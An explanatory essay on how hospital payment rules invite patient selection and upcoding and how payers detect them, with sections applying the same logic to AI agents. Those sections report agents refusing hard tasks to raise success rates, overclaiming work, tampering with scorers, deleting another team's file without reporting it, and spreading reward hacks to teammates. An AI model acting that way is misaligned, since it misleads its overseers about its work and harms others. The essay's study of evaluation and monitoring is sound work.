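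CMS looked at where owners sent their patients and found less favoritism than critics expected. At two of the three heart hospitals it visited, owners sent 65 and 75 percent of their cases to their own hospital, and at the third they split their cases about evenly between their own hospital and competitors. At all but one of the orthopedic and surgical hospitals, owners sent most of their inpatients to competitors. This is evidence against the idea that owners fill their own beds, but it doesn't rule out selection, because owners who send most of their patients elsewhere may still keep the easiest ones.

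Selection can also make a hospital look safer than it is. *Specialty Hospitals*, a 2005 issue brief with the same title as GAO's reports, describes a study of two heart procedures in which fewer patients died at specialty hospitals. After the researchers adjusted for patients' health and the number of procedures each hospital performed, the risk of death was similar.

### Why finer categories invite upcoding

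MedPAC's main remedy was to divide DRGs more finely by severity, so that healthier patients would bring in less money. It also proposed basing the weights on hospitals' estimated costs instead of the prices on their bills. In its simulation, adding severity classes reduced the expected profitability of surgical hospitals from 1.16 to 0.99 and that of orthopedic hospitals from 1.07 to 0.98. The figure for heart hospitals fell less, from 1.08 to 1.04, and switching to cost-based weights then lowered it to 0.99.

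With all four changes, 86 percent of Medicare's payments would go to categories within 5 percent of average profitability, up from 35 percent. MedPAC did not expect selection to disappear, because doctors will always know more about a patient's likely costs than Medicare does.

Finer categories have a drawback that MedPAC called "coding creep". When more of the payment depends on secondary diagnoses, hospitals have more to gain by reporting them.

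| | One price for everyone ($7,233) | Three prices, equal to the three costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from treating a mild patient | $2,333 | $0 |
| Loss from treating a severe patient | $2,567 | $0 |
| Gain from reporting a mild patient as severe | $0 | $4,900 |

When a hospital is paid one price, it gains by choosing its patients and has no reason to change their codes. Replacing that price with three levels removes the reason to choose between the levels but creates a strong reason to change the codes. Each new category adds another boundary that a hospital can move a patient across by changing a code.

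The exchange is worthwhile if the payer finds it easier to check a diagnosis than to discover whom the hospital avoided. That will often be true, since the payer can check a claim against the patient's chart but has no record of patients who never arrived. It is less true of diagnoses that depend heavily on a doctor's judgment. Paying part of each patient's actual costs, as Ellis and McGuire proposed in 1986, would reduce both temptations, but it would also give hospitals less reason to save money.

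Medicare made its categories finer in 2007 by adding severity levels, and a later study found much less selection. *Access, quality, and costs of care at physician owned hospitals* (BMJ, 2015) compared 219 doctor-owned hospitals with 1,967 others using 2010 data. Patients at the doctor-owned hospitals were 77.4 years old on average, against 78.4 elsewhere, and 23.2 percent of them came through an emergency department, against 29.0 percent. The two groups of patients had similar numbers of chronic diseases and a similar predicted risk of death, and about the same share used Medicaid. The study concluded that doctor-owned hospitals may treat slightly healthier patients but do not seem to systematically select profitable ones.

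The new severity levels may have reduced selection, but the two studies also covered different hospitals. Of the 219 hospitals in the BMJ study, 120 were general hospitals, while MedPAC had looked only at specialized ones. If selection was concentrated in small surgical and orthopedic hospitals, an average over all doctor-owned hospitals would hide most of it. The BMJ study is good evidence that doctor ownership doesn't always lead to selection, but weaker evidence that MedPAC was wrong about the hospitals it studied.

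### Surgeons with published scores

A published score can have the same effect as a price. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Each state adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so in principle taking a difficult case should not have hurt a surgeon's rating.

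*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients despite the adjustment. First, surgeons can see things about a patient that the adjustment leaves out. Second, a weak surgeon may do nearly as well as a strong one on healthy patients, so he can hide his weakness by operating only on them. Third, results for sick patients are harder to predict, and a surgeon may fear having his reputation ruined by a run of bad luck more than he values an equal run of good luck.

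The death rate among patients who had surgery can't show whether surgeons refused the sickest patients. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 800 are moderately ill and 200 are severely ill. Surgery kills 2 percent of the moderately ill and 10 percent of the severely ill, but 20 percent of the severely ill die without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 patients die, a rate of 3.6 percent. If they refuse the severely ill, the published rate falls to 2 percent, but total deaths rise to 56.

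Dranove and colleagues therefore used heart attack patients as a comparison group that surgeons had not chosen. A heart attack is an emergency, so nearly everyone who survives the first moments goes to the hospital, whatever the state publishes about its surgeons. They compared trends among elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. If bypass patients became healthier in the two states while heart attack patients did not, surgeons had probably become choosier.

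Dranove and colleagues found that surgery had shifted toward healthier patients and that the total number of operations had risen. Patients and hospitals were also better matched. According to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for them. But overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

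In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

Other researchers had credited New York's report cards with large improvements in care, but they mostly studied patients who had surgery, so selection could explain some of the improvement they saw. Dranove and colleagues' conclusion depends on heart care in the two states not having changed for some other reason at the same time. It also leaves open whether surgeons who received poor scores got better in later years.

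### When an AI agent can choose its tasks

An AI agent whose developer or user judges it by a success rate is in a similar position to the surgeons. It can raise the rate by getting better at its work or by doing easier work, and the three strategies translate fairly directly:

- Given a queue of bug reports, it takes the simple ones and perhaps spends extra effort polishing them.
- Given one large task, it does the easy part, such as the shortest files in the file review.
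- Given a hard task, it refuses it or passes it to a person or another agent.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones. On an even mix, its success rate is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

If nine tasks in ten are easy, the rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

Both figures are accurate, but the agent has not become better at either kind of task. A rival that succeeds on 97 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones would score 78.5 percent on the even mix and look worse than the selective agent, although the rival is better at both.

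Assigning a fixed set of tasks exposes this. Suppose the queue holds 200 easy and 200 hard tasks, and the agent takes 180 easy ones and 20 hard ones. It completes 171 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones, or 181 of the 200 it attempted. A tester who had assigned all 400 would count the 200 it skipped as undone and score it 181 out of 400, about 45 percent. An agent with the same skills that attempted everything would complete 290, or 72.5 percent. If there isn't time for 400 tasks, the tester can assign 200 at random, so that a slow agent doesn't look like a selective one.

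Difficulty weighting works even after the agent has chosen its tasks. The tester calculates the success rate separately for easy tasks (171 of 180) and hard ones (10 of 20), then averages the two with equal weight, which again gives 72.5 percent. But the hard-task rate depends on only 20 tasks, and an agent whose true rate is 35 or 65 percent could also succeed on 10 of them. If the agent had avoided hard tasks completely, there would be no hard-task rate to average. The agent may also have picked the easiest of the hard tasks, just as a hospital can pick the healthiest patients within a severity level.

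It is sometimes reasonable for an agent to be selective about tasks, just as it is for a small hospital without a kidney specialist to refer kidney patients elsewhere. A model that doesn't know the answer to a question should usually say so. Researchers who study this "selective answering" therefore measure both the share of questions a model attempts and its accuracy on those questions. A model that answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 27 right has an accuracy of 90 percent, while one that answers all 100 and gets 70 right has an accuracy of 70 percent. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

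A tester can put that harm into the score by giving one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty of *k* points for a wrong one. A model that believes it has a probability *p* of being right gains by answering only if

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with *k* = 3, when it is more than 75 percent sure. If the tester instead scores only accuracy on attempted questions, the model does best by answering only the question it is surest of.

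Payment can create the same problem for customer-service agents. Suppose a company pays a vendor $1 for each customer query its agent resolves. A password reset costs the vendor 10 cents in computing, and a disputed refund costs $2. The vendor gains if the agent handles the resets and either passes the disputes to the company's own staff or gives those customers a short answer and closes the case. The staff will then seem to be getting slower because only the hard cases reach them, just as the harder patients are left to general hospitals near a specialty hospital. To detect this, the company could send a random sample of queries to its staff before the agent sees them, and check how many customers come back about cases the agent closed.

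In OverclaimBench, agents left files unread in about two-thirds of the runs. This resembles skimping, but the evidence is indirect because a count of unread files doesn't show whether agents skipped the difficult ones or just stopped early. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to rate each file's difficulty in advance and test whether agents were more likely to skip the harder ones, controlling for length and position in the folder.

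Refusals can also distort comparisons between models on the benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five tasks, so its overall rates can be compared with the other models' only if those models are scored on just the two tasks it didn't refuse.

Whether an agent learns to choose easy tasks during training depends on what the developer rewards. If the developer assigns every task and gives no reward for a refusal, the agent gains nothing by avoiding hard tasks, though it may learn to attempt some it should have left to a person. If the developer leaves refused tasks out of the agent's average score, the agent can raise that score by refusing hard ones.

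Developers who correct for difficulty face the same trade-off that arises in hospital payment. Suppose a hard task earns twice the credit of an easy one, and the agent reports how hard each task was. The agent then has less reason to avoid hard tasks, but it can double its credit for an easy task by describing it as hard. The difficulty rating has to come from another source, such as a person who rated the tasks beforehand or other agents' success rate on the same tasks.

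## Finding outliers by comparison with peers

A study of a price change can show that hospitals as a group report too many top codes, but a payer with a limited number of auditors must also choose which hospitals to audit. A common way to choose is outlier detection, in which the payer compares each hospital's claims with those of similar hospitals and flags the hospital if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

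### How the comparison works

Suppose a payer suspects that some hospitals report too many pneumonia patients at the top severity level. With invented numbers, it could examine one hospital as follows:

1. The payer chooses peers, such as hospitals of similar size that treat similar illnesses.
2. It divides patients into groups by age, earlier illnesses and anything else that affects severity. At the peers, 30 percent of patients under 75 and 50 percent of older patients have a top code.
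3. It applies those rates to the hospital's own patients. The hospital has 200 in each group, so the payer expects 60 + 100 = 160 top codes, or 40 percent.
4. It measures the gap. The hospital reported 188 top codes, or 47 percent, which is 28 more than expected.
5. It works out how easily chance could have produced that gap.
6. It ranks all the hospitals and sends auditors to the ones at the top.

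For the fifth step, the payer needs the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. With an expected share *p* and *n* patients, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 400 patients and a share of 40 percent, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, so the hospital's 7-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors. An honest hospital would have a gap that large by chance about one time in 500. With only 50 patients, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the same gap is about 1.0 standard errors and would occur by chance about one time in six.

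When a payer tests many hospitals, some honest ones will stand out by chance. Among 3,000 honest hospitals, about 68 would be more than two standard errors above their peers, and about four would be more than three standard errors above.

The formula also assumes that honest hospitals differ only by luck, but some have doctors who document more thoroughly. Suppose honest hospitals' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. For a hospital with 400 patients, the combined standard deviation is then √(2.4² + 4²), or about 4.7 points, so the hospital at 47 percent is only 1.5 standard deviations above its peers. A payer that ignores these underlying differences will flag large hospitals over trivial gaps, because the standard error shrinks as the number of patients grows.

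Federal investigators have screened for unusual hospitals. Relias Media's *OIG identifies 46 hospitals for DRG 475 upcoding* describes one such screen, for a category that covered patients on continuous mechanical ventilation. Each upcoded case cost Medicare about $10,000. The Inspector General's office picked out 46 of 3,714 hospitals and referred all 46 to its investigators.

### Models that score claims

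If a payer has results from past audits, it can also estimate which individual claims are wrong. *A Statistical Model to Detect DRG Upcoding* (Rosenberg, Fryback and Katz, 2000) uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the probability of a wrong DRG separately for each main reason for admission. When the payer has audited few claims of one kind, the estimate depends more on the results for other kinds.

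They proposed that the insurer audit a claim only if the predicted recovery exceeds the cost of the audit. A 10 percent chance of a $3,000 error is worth $300 on average, so it justifies an audit that costs $200 but not one that costs $400. Under this rule, the insurer would have audited 88 percent of the claims in the data and recovered 98 percent of the overpayments.

That is a modest saving, but the insurer had already selected all of these claims for audit because they looked suspicious. The model might save more work on a full set of claims, most of which are sound, but Rosenberg and colleagues left that test for later.

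Past audits are often out of date and cover only some kinds of claims, so Luo and Gallagher (2010), in *Unsupervised DRG Upcoding Detection in Healthcare Databases*, designed a method that doesn't need them. According to Crawford and Petela (2022), in *Applications of Machine Learning to the Identification of Anomalous ER Claims*, the method first uses decision trees to sort patients into groups of similar patients, then tests whether the DRGs in each group could all have come from the same distribution.

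A chi-squared test is one standard way to make such a comparison. Suppose the peers put 50, 30 and 20 percent of similar patients in the low, middle and top DRG, while one hospital puts 40, 30 and 30 of its 100 patients there. The test adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected number:

(40 − 50)²/50 + (30 − 30)²/30 + (30 − 20)²/20 = 7

A value this high would occur by chance alone about 3 percent of the time. Luo and Gallagher applied their method to hip replacements and heart attacks. Their results were consistent with experts' assumptions, which is weaker evidence than an audit of the flagged cases.

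Crawford and Petela scored emergency-room claims for an insurer in Texas. Each claim has a severity code from 1 to 5, and the claim's score is the share of other claims with similar diagnoses that have the same code or a higher one. A low score is suspicious because it means few similar claims were coded that high. Claims from free-standing emergency rooms averaged 0.66 and those from hospitals averaged 0.79, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

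The 9,793 claims contained 1,951 diagnoses, many too rare to compare, so Crawford and Petela grouped the diagnoses into ten clusters by average severity code. If every emergency room exaggerates the same diagnosis, this method can miss it, because that diagnosis ends up in a cluster with truly severe ones, where the exaggerated claims look normal.

They also trained a model on 20,086 reviewed claims to predict how much money a review would save. Reviewing the 10 percent of claims that the model ranked highest saved $21.6 million, compared with $15.4 million for the 10 percent with the largest bills. This 40 percent advantage fell to 12 percent when the insurer reviewed half of all claims.

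### Ranking hospitals with several detectors

*Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2022) ranks hospitals instead of claims, using 11.2 million Medicare claims from 7,661 hospitals in 2017. Its method, like Luo and Gallagher's, was not trained on known fraud. It combines three kinds of detector.

The spending detector predicts what Medicare paid for each patient's hospital stays that year:

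payments = effect of medical history and home area + Σ α*ⱼ* × (stays at hospital *j*) + error

Here α*ⱼ* is the extra cost of a stay at hospital *j* that the patient's home area and previous five years of care do not explain. The researchers left out the 2017 diagnoses because the hospitals under suspicion had reported them.

The diagnosis detector uses data on how often each hospital uses each of more than 40,000 diagnosis and procedure codes. An upcoding hospital may misuse only a few of them, so five algorithms search small subsets of codes for unusual patterns. One algorithm, isolation forest, repeatedly splits the hospitals by whether they use a randomly chosen code more or less often than a random cutoff. A hospital that ends up alone after a few splits is unusual.

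The peer detector finds hospitals that treat the same parts of the body in similar proportions, or whose patients have similar chronic illnesses. The researchers did not match hospitals on their DRGs, since that could pair one upcoder with another. The detector then compares how often the hospital and its peers use each DRG:

excess per stay = Σ price of DRG × (hospital's share − peers' share)

Take three severity levels that pay $4,900, $7,000 and $9,800. If the peers' shares are 30, 30 and 40 percent and the hospital's are 25, 28 and 47 percent, the excess is

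$4,900 × (−0.05) + $7,000 × (−0.02) + $9,800 × 0.07 = $301

The detectors produce eight rankings: one from spending, five from diagnosis codes and two from comparisons with peers. Shekhar and colleagues merged them by instant-runoff voting, in which each ranking's top hospital receives a vote and a hospital with a majority takes first place. They then removed that hospital and repeated the count for second place, and so on. The five diagnosis-code rankings are a majority, so they can settle a place when they agree.

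An auditor also needs to know why a hospital ranks highly. The spending and peer detectors explain the ranking in dollars. For the diagnosis detector, the researchers calculated SHAP values, which estimate how much each code adds to the hospital's score. The codes that mattered most tended to have high payments and vague descriptions, with words such as "other" or "unspecified", and were not mainly codes for rare diseases.

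To test the ranking, Shekhar and colleagues searched for hospitals' names in thousands of Justice Department press releases about Medicare. About 1 hospital in 20 appeared in them, but 21 of the 50 highest-ranked did, roughly eight times as many as random selection would find. The peer detector by itself did much worse, about as well as ranking hospitals by their average payment.

The researchers regard 21 as a minimum, because the Justice Department can't pursue every fraud. But a hospital can appear in a press release for something unrelated to its flagged codes. The top-ranked hospital, the Cleveland Clinic, had settled one case over billing for a spinal procedure and another over payments to referring doctors at a health system it had acquired, but the code that contributed most to its score was for follow-up care after a severe allergic reaction. Shekhar and colleagues say their data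 are not evidence of fraud by the clinic.

High-ranked hospitals also treat more patients than average and are mostly in cities. If large hospitals attract more lawsuits regardless of how they code, some of the eightfold improvement is due to size. The result is good evidence that the ranking finds hospitals likely to face enforcement, but weaker evidence that it finds false codes.

### Doctors who billed impossible hours

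Some reports are implausible regardless of what other providers report. A doctor who bills for sixty 25-minute visits in one day is claiming 25 hours of work.

Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, added up the time doctors would have needed for the services they billed to Medicare in 2012 and 2013. About 2,300 doctors, or 3 percent of those with at least 20 hours of such services, billed for more than 100 hours a week. Their 2016 working paper uses as a benchmark a national survey in which no doctor spent more than 50 hours a week on Medicare patients.

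The flagged doctors also used codes for more intensive services more often than other doctors did, especially where those codes added more revenue. This makes overbilling a more likely explanation than long working days, though Fang and Gong call the evidence only suggestive.

The check depends on counting services correctly. In a published comment on the study, Matsumoto (2020) points out that yearly totals can overstate how many services a doctor performed because of how Medicare billing works. Some of the impossible hours may therefore result from overcounting. He recommends that auditors use individual claims instead.

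The limit also has to be generous to avoid accusing busy doctors, so it misses moderate exaggeration. A doctor who works 30 hours and bills for 60 would pass.

### Why most flags can be false

Medical charts are a better guide than lawsuits to whether a flag is right. *Using Software to Detect Upcoding of Hospital Bills* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 1998) tested two commercial programs on Medicare claims from 1996. Investigators selected 50 hospitals with high predicted rates of upcoding and 20 others, and had independent coders recode 2,622 of the stays without first seeing the hospitals' codes.

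The programs did fairly well at identifying hospitals that upcoded. Flagged hospitals had upcoded 11.5 percent of the sampled claims, compared with 5.3 percent at the others, but the coders found no upcoding in 6 of the 50 flagged hospitals.

The programs were much worse at picking claims. The coders found 254 upcoded claims, or 9.7 percent of the sample.

| | One program | The other program |
|---|---|---|
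| Claims flagged | 685 | 1,284 |
| Flagged claims that were upcoded | 133 (19%) | 147 (11%) |
| Upcoded claims missed | 121 | 107 |

An auditor choosing claims at random would have been right 9.7 percent of the time, so the second program's flags were barely better than chance.

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when the behavior is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hospitals upcode heavily, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It flags 18 upcoders and 49 other hospitals, so only 27 percent of its flags are right. In general, if a share π of hospitals upcode, the detector catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

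share of flags that are right = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

The payer can raise the threshold. If the detector then catches 60 percent of upcoders and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it flags 12 upcoders and about 10 other hospitals. More than half of its flags are now correct, but it misses eight upcoders instead of two.

The same arithmetic can make a poor detector look good where upcoding is common. The Inspector General's report names three DRGs in which the programs performed best.

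| DRG | Claims upcoded | Flags that were right, by program |
|---|---|---|
| Lung edema and respiratory failure | 41% | 60% and 47% |
| Respiratory infections | 35% | 36% and 36% |
| Other circulatory diagnoses | 30% | 86% and 42% |

For respiratory infections, both programs' flags were right 36 percent of the time, barely better than the 35 percent expected from random picks.

A detector that raises many false flags can still be useful if a flag only leads an auditor to open a chart, but its flags are a poor basis for withholding payment.

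### Sicker patients, shared habits and careful hospitals

A referral center that receives the sickest patients from a whole region will report more severe cases even if every code is accurate. The spending detector attributed an extra $29,844 per stay to the Cleveland Clinic, nearly three times the average. Shekhar and colleagues reply that its closest peers, NewYork-Presbyterian and Beth Israel Deaconess, are also prestigious specialist hospitals. That partly answers this concern, but one hospital's patients can still arrive sicker than another's even when both hospitals treat the same parts of the body.

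Their revised paper, *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?* (2024), repeats the analysis with emergency patients, who have less opportunity to choose a hospital. In this test, the 50 highest-ranked hospitals included 2.5 times as many named by the Justice Department as random selection would find, down from about eight times in the original analysis. The ranking still does better than chance, but the drop may mean that sicker patients choosing certain hospitals explained part of the original result. The smaller set of claims could also have caused the drop.

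A hospital that upcodes at the same rate as its peers will look normal when compared with them. *Monitoring the Accuracy of Hospital Coding* (Brown, 1999), a report by the Inspector General at the time, gives further results from the software test. Flagged hospitals had upcoded 37.7 percent of their respiratory infection claims, but the comparison hospitals had also upcoded 18.5 percent of theirs. The comparison figure is based on only five upcoded claims, though a larger national sample also found a rate of 11 percent.

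A payer can use a standard from outside the current group, as Crespin and colleagues did by predicting later severity from 2011 coding. Brown also checked whether the errors favored the hospitals. The comparison hospitals upcoded and downcoded at similar rates, 5.2 and 3.9 percent of claims, while the flagged hospitals upcoded 11.4 percent and downcoded 5.1 percent. This check works less well within a single expensive DRG, because few of its patients could belong in a costlier one.

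A hospital that knows the threshold can upcode and stay just below it. If the payer flags hospitals two standard errors above their peers, a hospital with 400 pneumonia patients can report 179 top codes instead of 160. At $2,800 each, the 19 extra codes bring in $53,200 a year. A hospital with 50 patients can inflate its count by a larger proportion, reporting 26 top codes instead of 20.

Combining several years of claims reduces this room. After four years, the larger hospital has reported 716 top codes for 1,600 patients. That share is still less than 45 percent, but it is now 3.9 standard errors above its peers' rate.

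### AI agents on identical tasks

A tester can give fifty AI agents the same task, so differences between their results can't come from one agent having received harder work. A payer comparing hospitals doesn't have this option, because it can't send the same patient to all of them.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models in this way, using how often each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

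Cheating here includes overclaiming, tampering with the scorer, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

Chance affects the models' rates even when the tasks are identical. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be luck, but the gap between 0.8 and 1.1 percent would reach two standard errors only with more than 8,000 independent runs of each model. With fewer runs, the order of the models at the top of such a table means little.

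The tester also has to recognize cheating, and both people and language models make mistakes as judges. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on their judgment by building shortcuts into coding and command-line tasks. Software can detect when an agent takes one, so the same standard applies to every model.

Outside such tests, agents again do different work. A company that uses its agent to audit hundreds of files will probably see more overclaims than one that uses the same model for short bug fixes, so a fair comparison has to adjust for the length and type of task.

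### Copies that share a fault

Hospitals have separate managers and staff, but a thousand copies of one model have the same training. If every copy overclaims in 40 percent of long tasks, none stands out. Comparing copies can reveal a broken tool or a badly written instruction that affects only some of them, but it will not reveal a habit they all learned in training.

Comparing different models is better, but they can share faults too. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*), and every model in OverclaimBench overclaimed. A model that cheats or overclaims at an average rate for such a group may still be unreliable, so a tester also needs a standard that does not depend on other models.

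Agents that work together can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six models. The agents could cheat to pass an automated check, and many could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

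When an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated, so rejection did not fully stop the spread. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no submissions to copy, where 70 percent of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record.

When agents copy each other's cheating, the outlier method becomes less reliable in two ways. The average rises as cheating spreads, so each cheating agent looks more normal. The standard error formula also assumes that agents' results are independent, which isn't true when they copy each other. If the results of agents in a team have a correlation of 0.1, fifty of them give a tester about as much information as eight independent agents. A tester should therefore compare whole teams that have had no contact, or include agents that work alone.

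### Searching work records for unusual behavior

Developers and testers can look for outliers in the work record as well as in the final report. NIST, the US standards agency, used an automated tool to search the records of past agent evaluations for cheating, such as an agent looking up a solution it was not supposed to have. People then confirmed each case that NIST reported. Their review removes false flags but can't find cheating that the tool missed, and NIST warns that its figures don't measure how often models cheat.

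Fang and Gong's check on working hours has a simple equivalent for agents. Suppose an agent reports that it read 221 files in full, and the files contain 300,000 words. If the work record shows that the agent received only 90,000 words from all sources, the claim is false, and no comparison with other agents is needed. Similarly, an agent that worked for nine minutes can't have run a twelve-minute set of tests from start to finish. These checks need only totals, so they take little enough computation to run on every report.

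Matsumoto's warning about counting also applies here. An honest agent can appear to have claimed work it could not have done if a subagent read some of the files and that reading was recorded in a separate log.

A developer should also expect a larger share of flags to be false in ordinary use than in a benchmark where overclaims are more common. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of overclaims and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest reports. In OverclaimBench, 35.9 percent of reports falsely claimed a full review, so 91 percent of the monitor's flags would be correct. If 1 percent of ordinary reports are overclaims, only 15 percent of its flags would be correct.

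## Checking a claim against the record

A payer can compare hospitals to find suspicious claims, but someone has to read the patients' charts to learn which claims are wrong. Medicare leaves much of this work to recovery auditors, private firms that keep a share of the money they recover.

### A recovery audit from start to finish

Four firms audit hospital stays for Medicare, each in its own part of the country. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, describes what happens to a claim:

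1. The firm runs its own algorithm on claims that Medicare has already paid and flags those with possible problems, such as a wrong code or missing documents.
2. It asks the hospital for the records behind each flagged claim.
3. A nurse or medical coder working for the firm reads the records and decides whether Medicare paid the right amount.
4. The firm sends the hospital a letter with its decision, its reasons, and the sum that the hospital must repay or will receive.
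5. The hospital accepts the decision or appeals, first to the firm itself and then to higher levels.

Suppose a hospital received $9,800 for a stay with sepsis as the major complication. If the reviewer finds no sign of sepsis in the chart but accepts an ordinary complication, the right payment was $7,000, and the hospital receives a demand letter for the $2,800 difference. The firm's fee is 9 to 12.5 percent of what it recovers after appeals, or $252 to $350 here.

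In 2011 reviewers manually checked claims that an algorithm had picked out as suspicious. For 57 percent of them, the charts supported the payment. Medicare had paid too much on 37 percent and too little on 6 percent.

Recovery auditing grew quickly from 2011, when Medicare began to let auditing firms question whether a patient had needed a hospital stay. The firms reclaimed $229 million from hospitals in 2010 and $3.15 billion in 2012. At the program's peak, they audited 4 percent of admissions and took back about $1 million a year from the average hospital.

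Hospitals objected. In a 2012 survey by the American Hospital Association, most said the program had raised their administrative costs, and the biggest expenses were staff training and software to track the audits. Medicare paused the program to examine the complaints, and by 2015 it had cut auditing back sharply. Even so, by 2020 the firms had reviewed at least one stay at 96 percent of hospitals.

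### Supported, needed and given

Take again the 78-year-old with pneumonia whose hospital lists low sodium as a complication. An auditor can ask three separate questions about her stay:

- Does the chart support the diagnosis? The auditor looks for the blood test and for a doctor's note that names the condition.
- Did she need the care? The auditor has to judge whether a patient in her state could have gone home.
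- Did the hospital give the care? The auditor looks for traces of the treatment, such as the repeat blood tests.

A stay can pass two of these checks and fail the third. The patient's sodium may really have fallen, and the hospital may have treated it, but she could have recovered at home.

Most of the growth after 2011 came from checking whether patients had needed to stay. Short stays are especially profitable under a fixed price. Shi cites a MedPAC finding that they brought in about twice as much, relative to their cost, as longer stays. But need is the hardest of the three to judge from a chart, because two competent doctors can read the same notes and disagree.

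In 2013 Medicare replaced part of that judgment with a rule based on time. If a patient's time in the hospital crossed two midnights, auditors had to presume that the stay was necessary. Anyone can check whether a stay meets this rule, but the cutoff is arbitrary. A patient who arrives at 11 p.m. reaches the second midnight after 25 hours, while one who arrives at 1 a.m. reaches it after 47.

Evidence about care can also show that a diagnosis is false. LeadingAge's *HHS OIG Says MA Organizations Overpaid $462M* describes a May 2026 report in which the Inspector General checked 97 members of private Medicare plans whose doctors' records listed an acute stroke that no hospital had reported that year. The check confirmed none of the 97 diagnoses. People who have a stroke nearly always go to a hospital, so the missing hospital record was a good reason to doubt the doctor's entry.

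### From a sample to a total

Auditors can't read every chart, so they often review a random sample and use its errors to estimate the errors in the rest, a method called extrapolation.

In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 claims and an auditor draws 100 at random. Medicare overpaid 20 of them by $2,800 each and paid the other 80 correctly. The average overpayment is $560 per claim, which gives an estimate for all the claims of

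10,000 × $560 = $5.6 million

A different sample of 100 claims would have given a different estimate. The overpayments in the sample have a standard deviation of $1,120, so the standard error of the average is $1,120/√100 = $112. A 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the average, from $376 to $744 per claim, or from $3.8 million to $7.4 million in total. A cautious payer demands $3.8 million, because the hospital probably owes at least that much. With a sample of 400 claims and the same error rate, the lower end would rise to $4.7 million, so a payer that reads more charts can justify a larger demand.

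The Inspector General's 2021 audit of a plan run by the insurer Humana worked this way. Florida Bulldog (2021) reports that auditors found $249,279 in net overpayments for 200 patients and estimated that the plan was overpaid by at least $197.7 million in 2015. Healthcare Dive notes that the $197.7 million figure was lower than the auditors' own estimate of about $263 million.

Humana disputed the result and the use of sampling, according to AIS Health's *Humana Disputes OIG's Audit, Questions Use of Sampling* (2021). The standard error depends on how many charts the auditors read and how much the errors vary, and hardly at all on how many charts they leave unread. The size of the contract, some 485,000 members, is therefore a weak reason to reject a sample of 200 patients. An insurer has a better objection if the sample was not random or the reviewers applied the wrong standard to each chart.

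An extrapolation is also valid only for the group the sample came from. In an audit of a Humana plan in Louisiana, the Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* found that medical records did not support the diagnosis in 218 of 240 cases, or 91 percent. Many of the errors involved an illness from the patient's past, as Becker's reports in *Humana received $10.5M in Medicare Advantage overpayments, OIG audit finds*. The auditors had sampled only diagnoses with a high risk of error, such as acute strokes and heart attacks, so the 91 percent rate cannot be applied to all of the plan's diagnoses.

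Suppose an algorithm flags 500 of 10,000 claims. Auditors find errors in 80 percent of the flagged claims, and 5 percent of the other 9,500 also contain errors. The true number of claims with errors is 400 + 475 = 875. Applying the 80 percent rate to all 10,000 claims would give 8,000, more than nine times the true number. For the same reason, the 37 percent of recovery audits that found an overpayment in 2011 can't be used as the error rate for hospital claims in general.

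In September 2026 the Inspector General published two more audits of high-risk diagnoses, at HumanaChoice and UnitedHealthcare of Wisconsin. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) puts the overpayments at almost $180 million over 2020 and 2021. HumanaChoice received about $131 million of this (Chastain, 2026, *HHS OIG*) and the UnitedHealthcare plan at least $46.9 million (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*). The Inspector General also audits hospitals this way. In the same week, its *What's New* page listed an audit that found at least $12.4 million in overpayments to Methodist Hospital.

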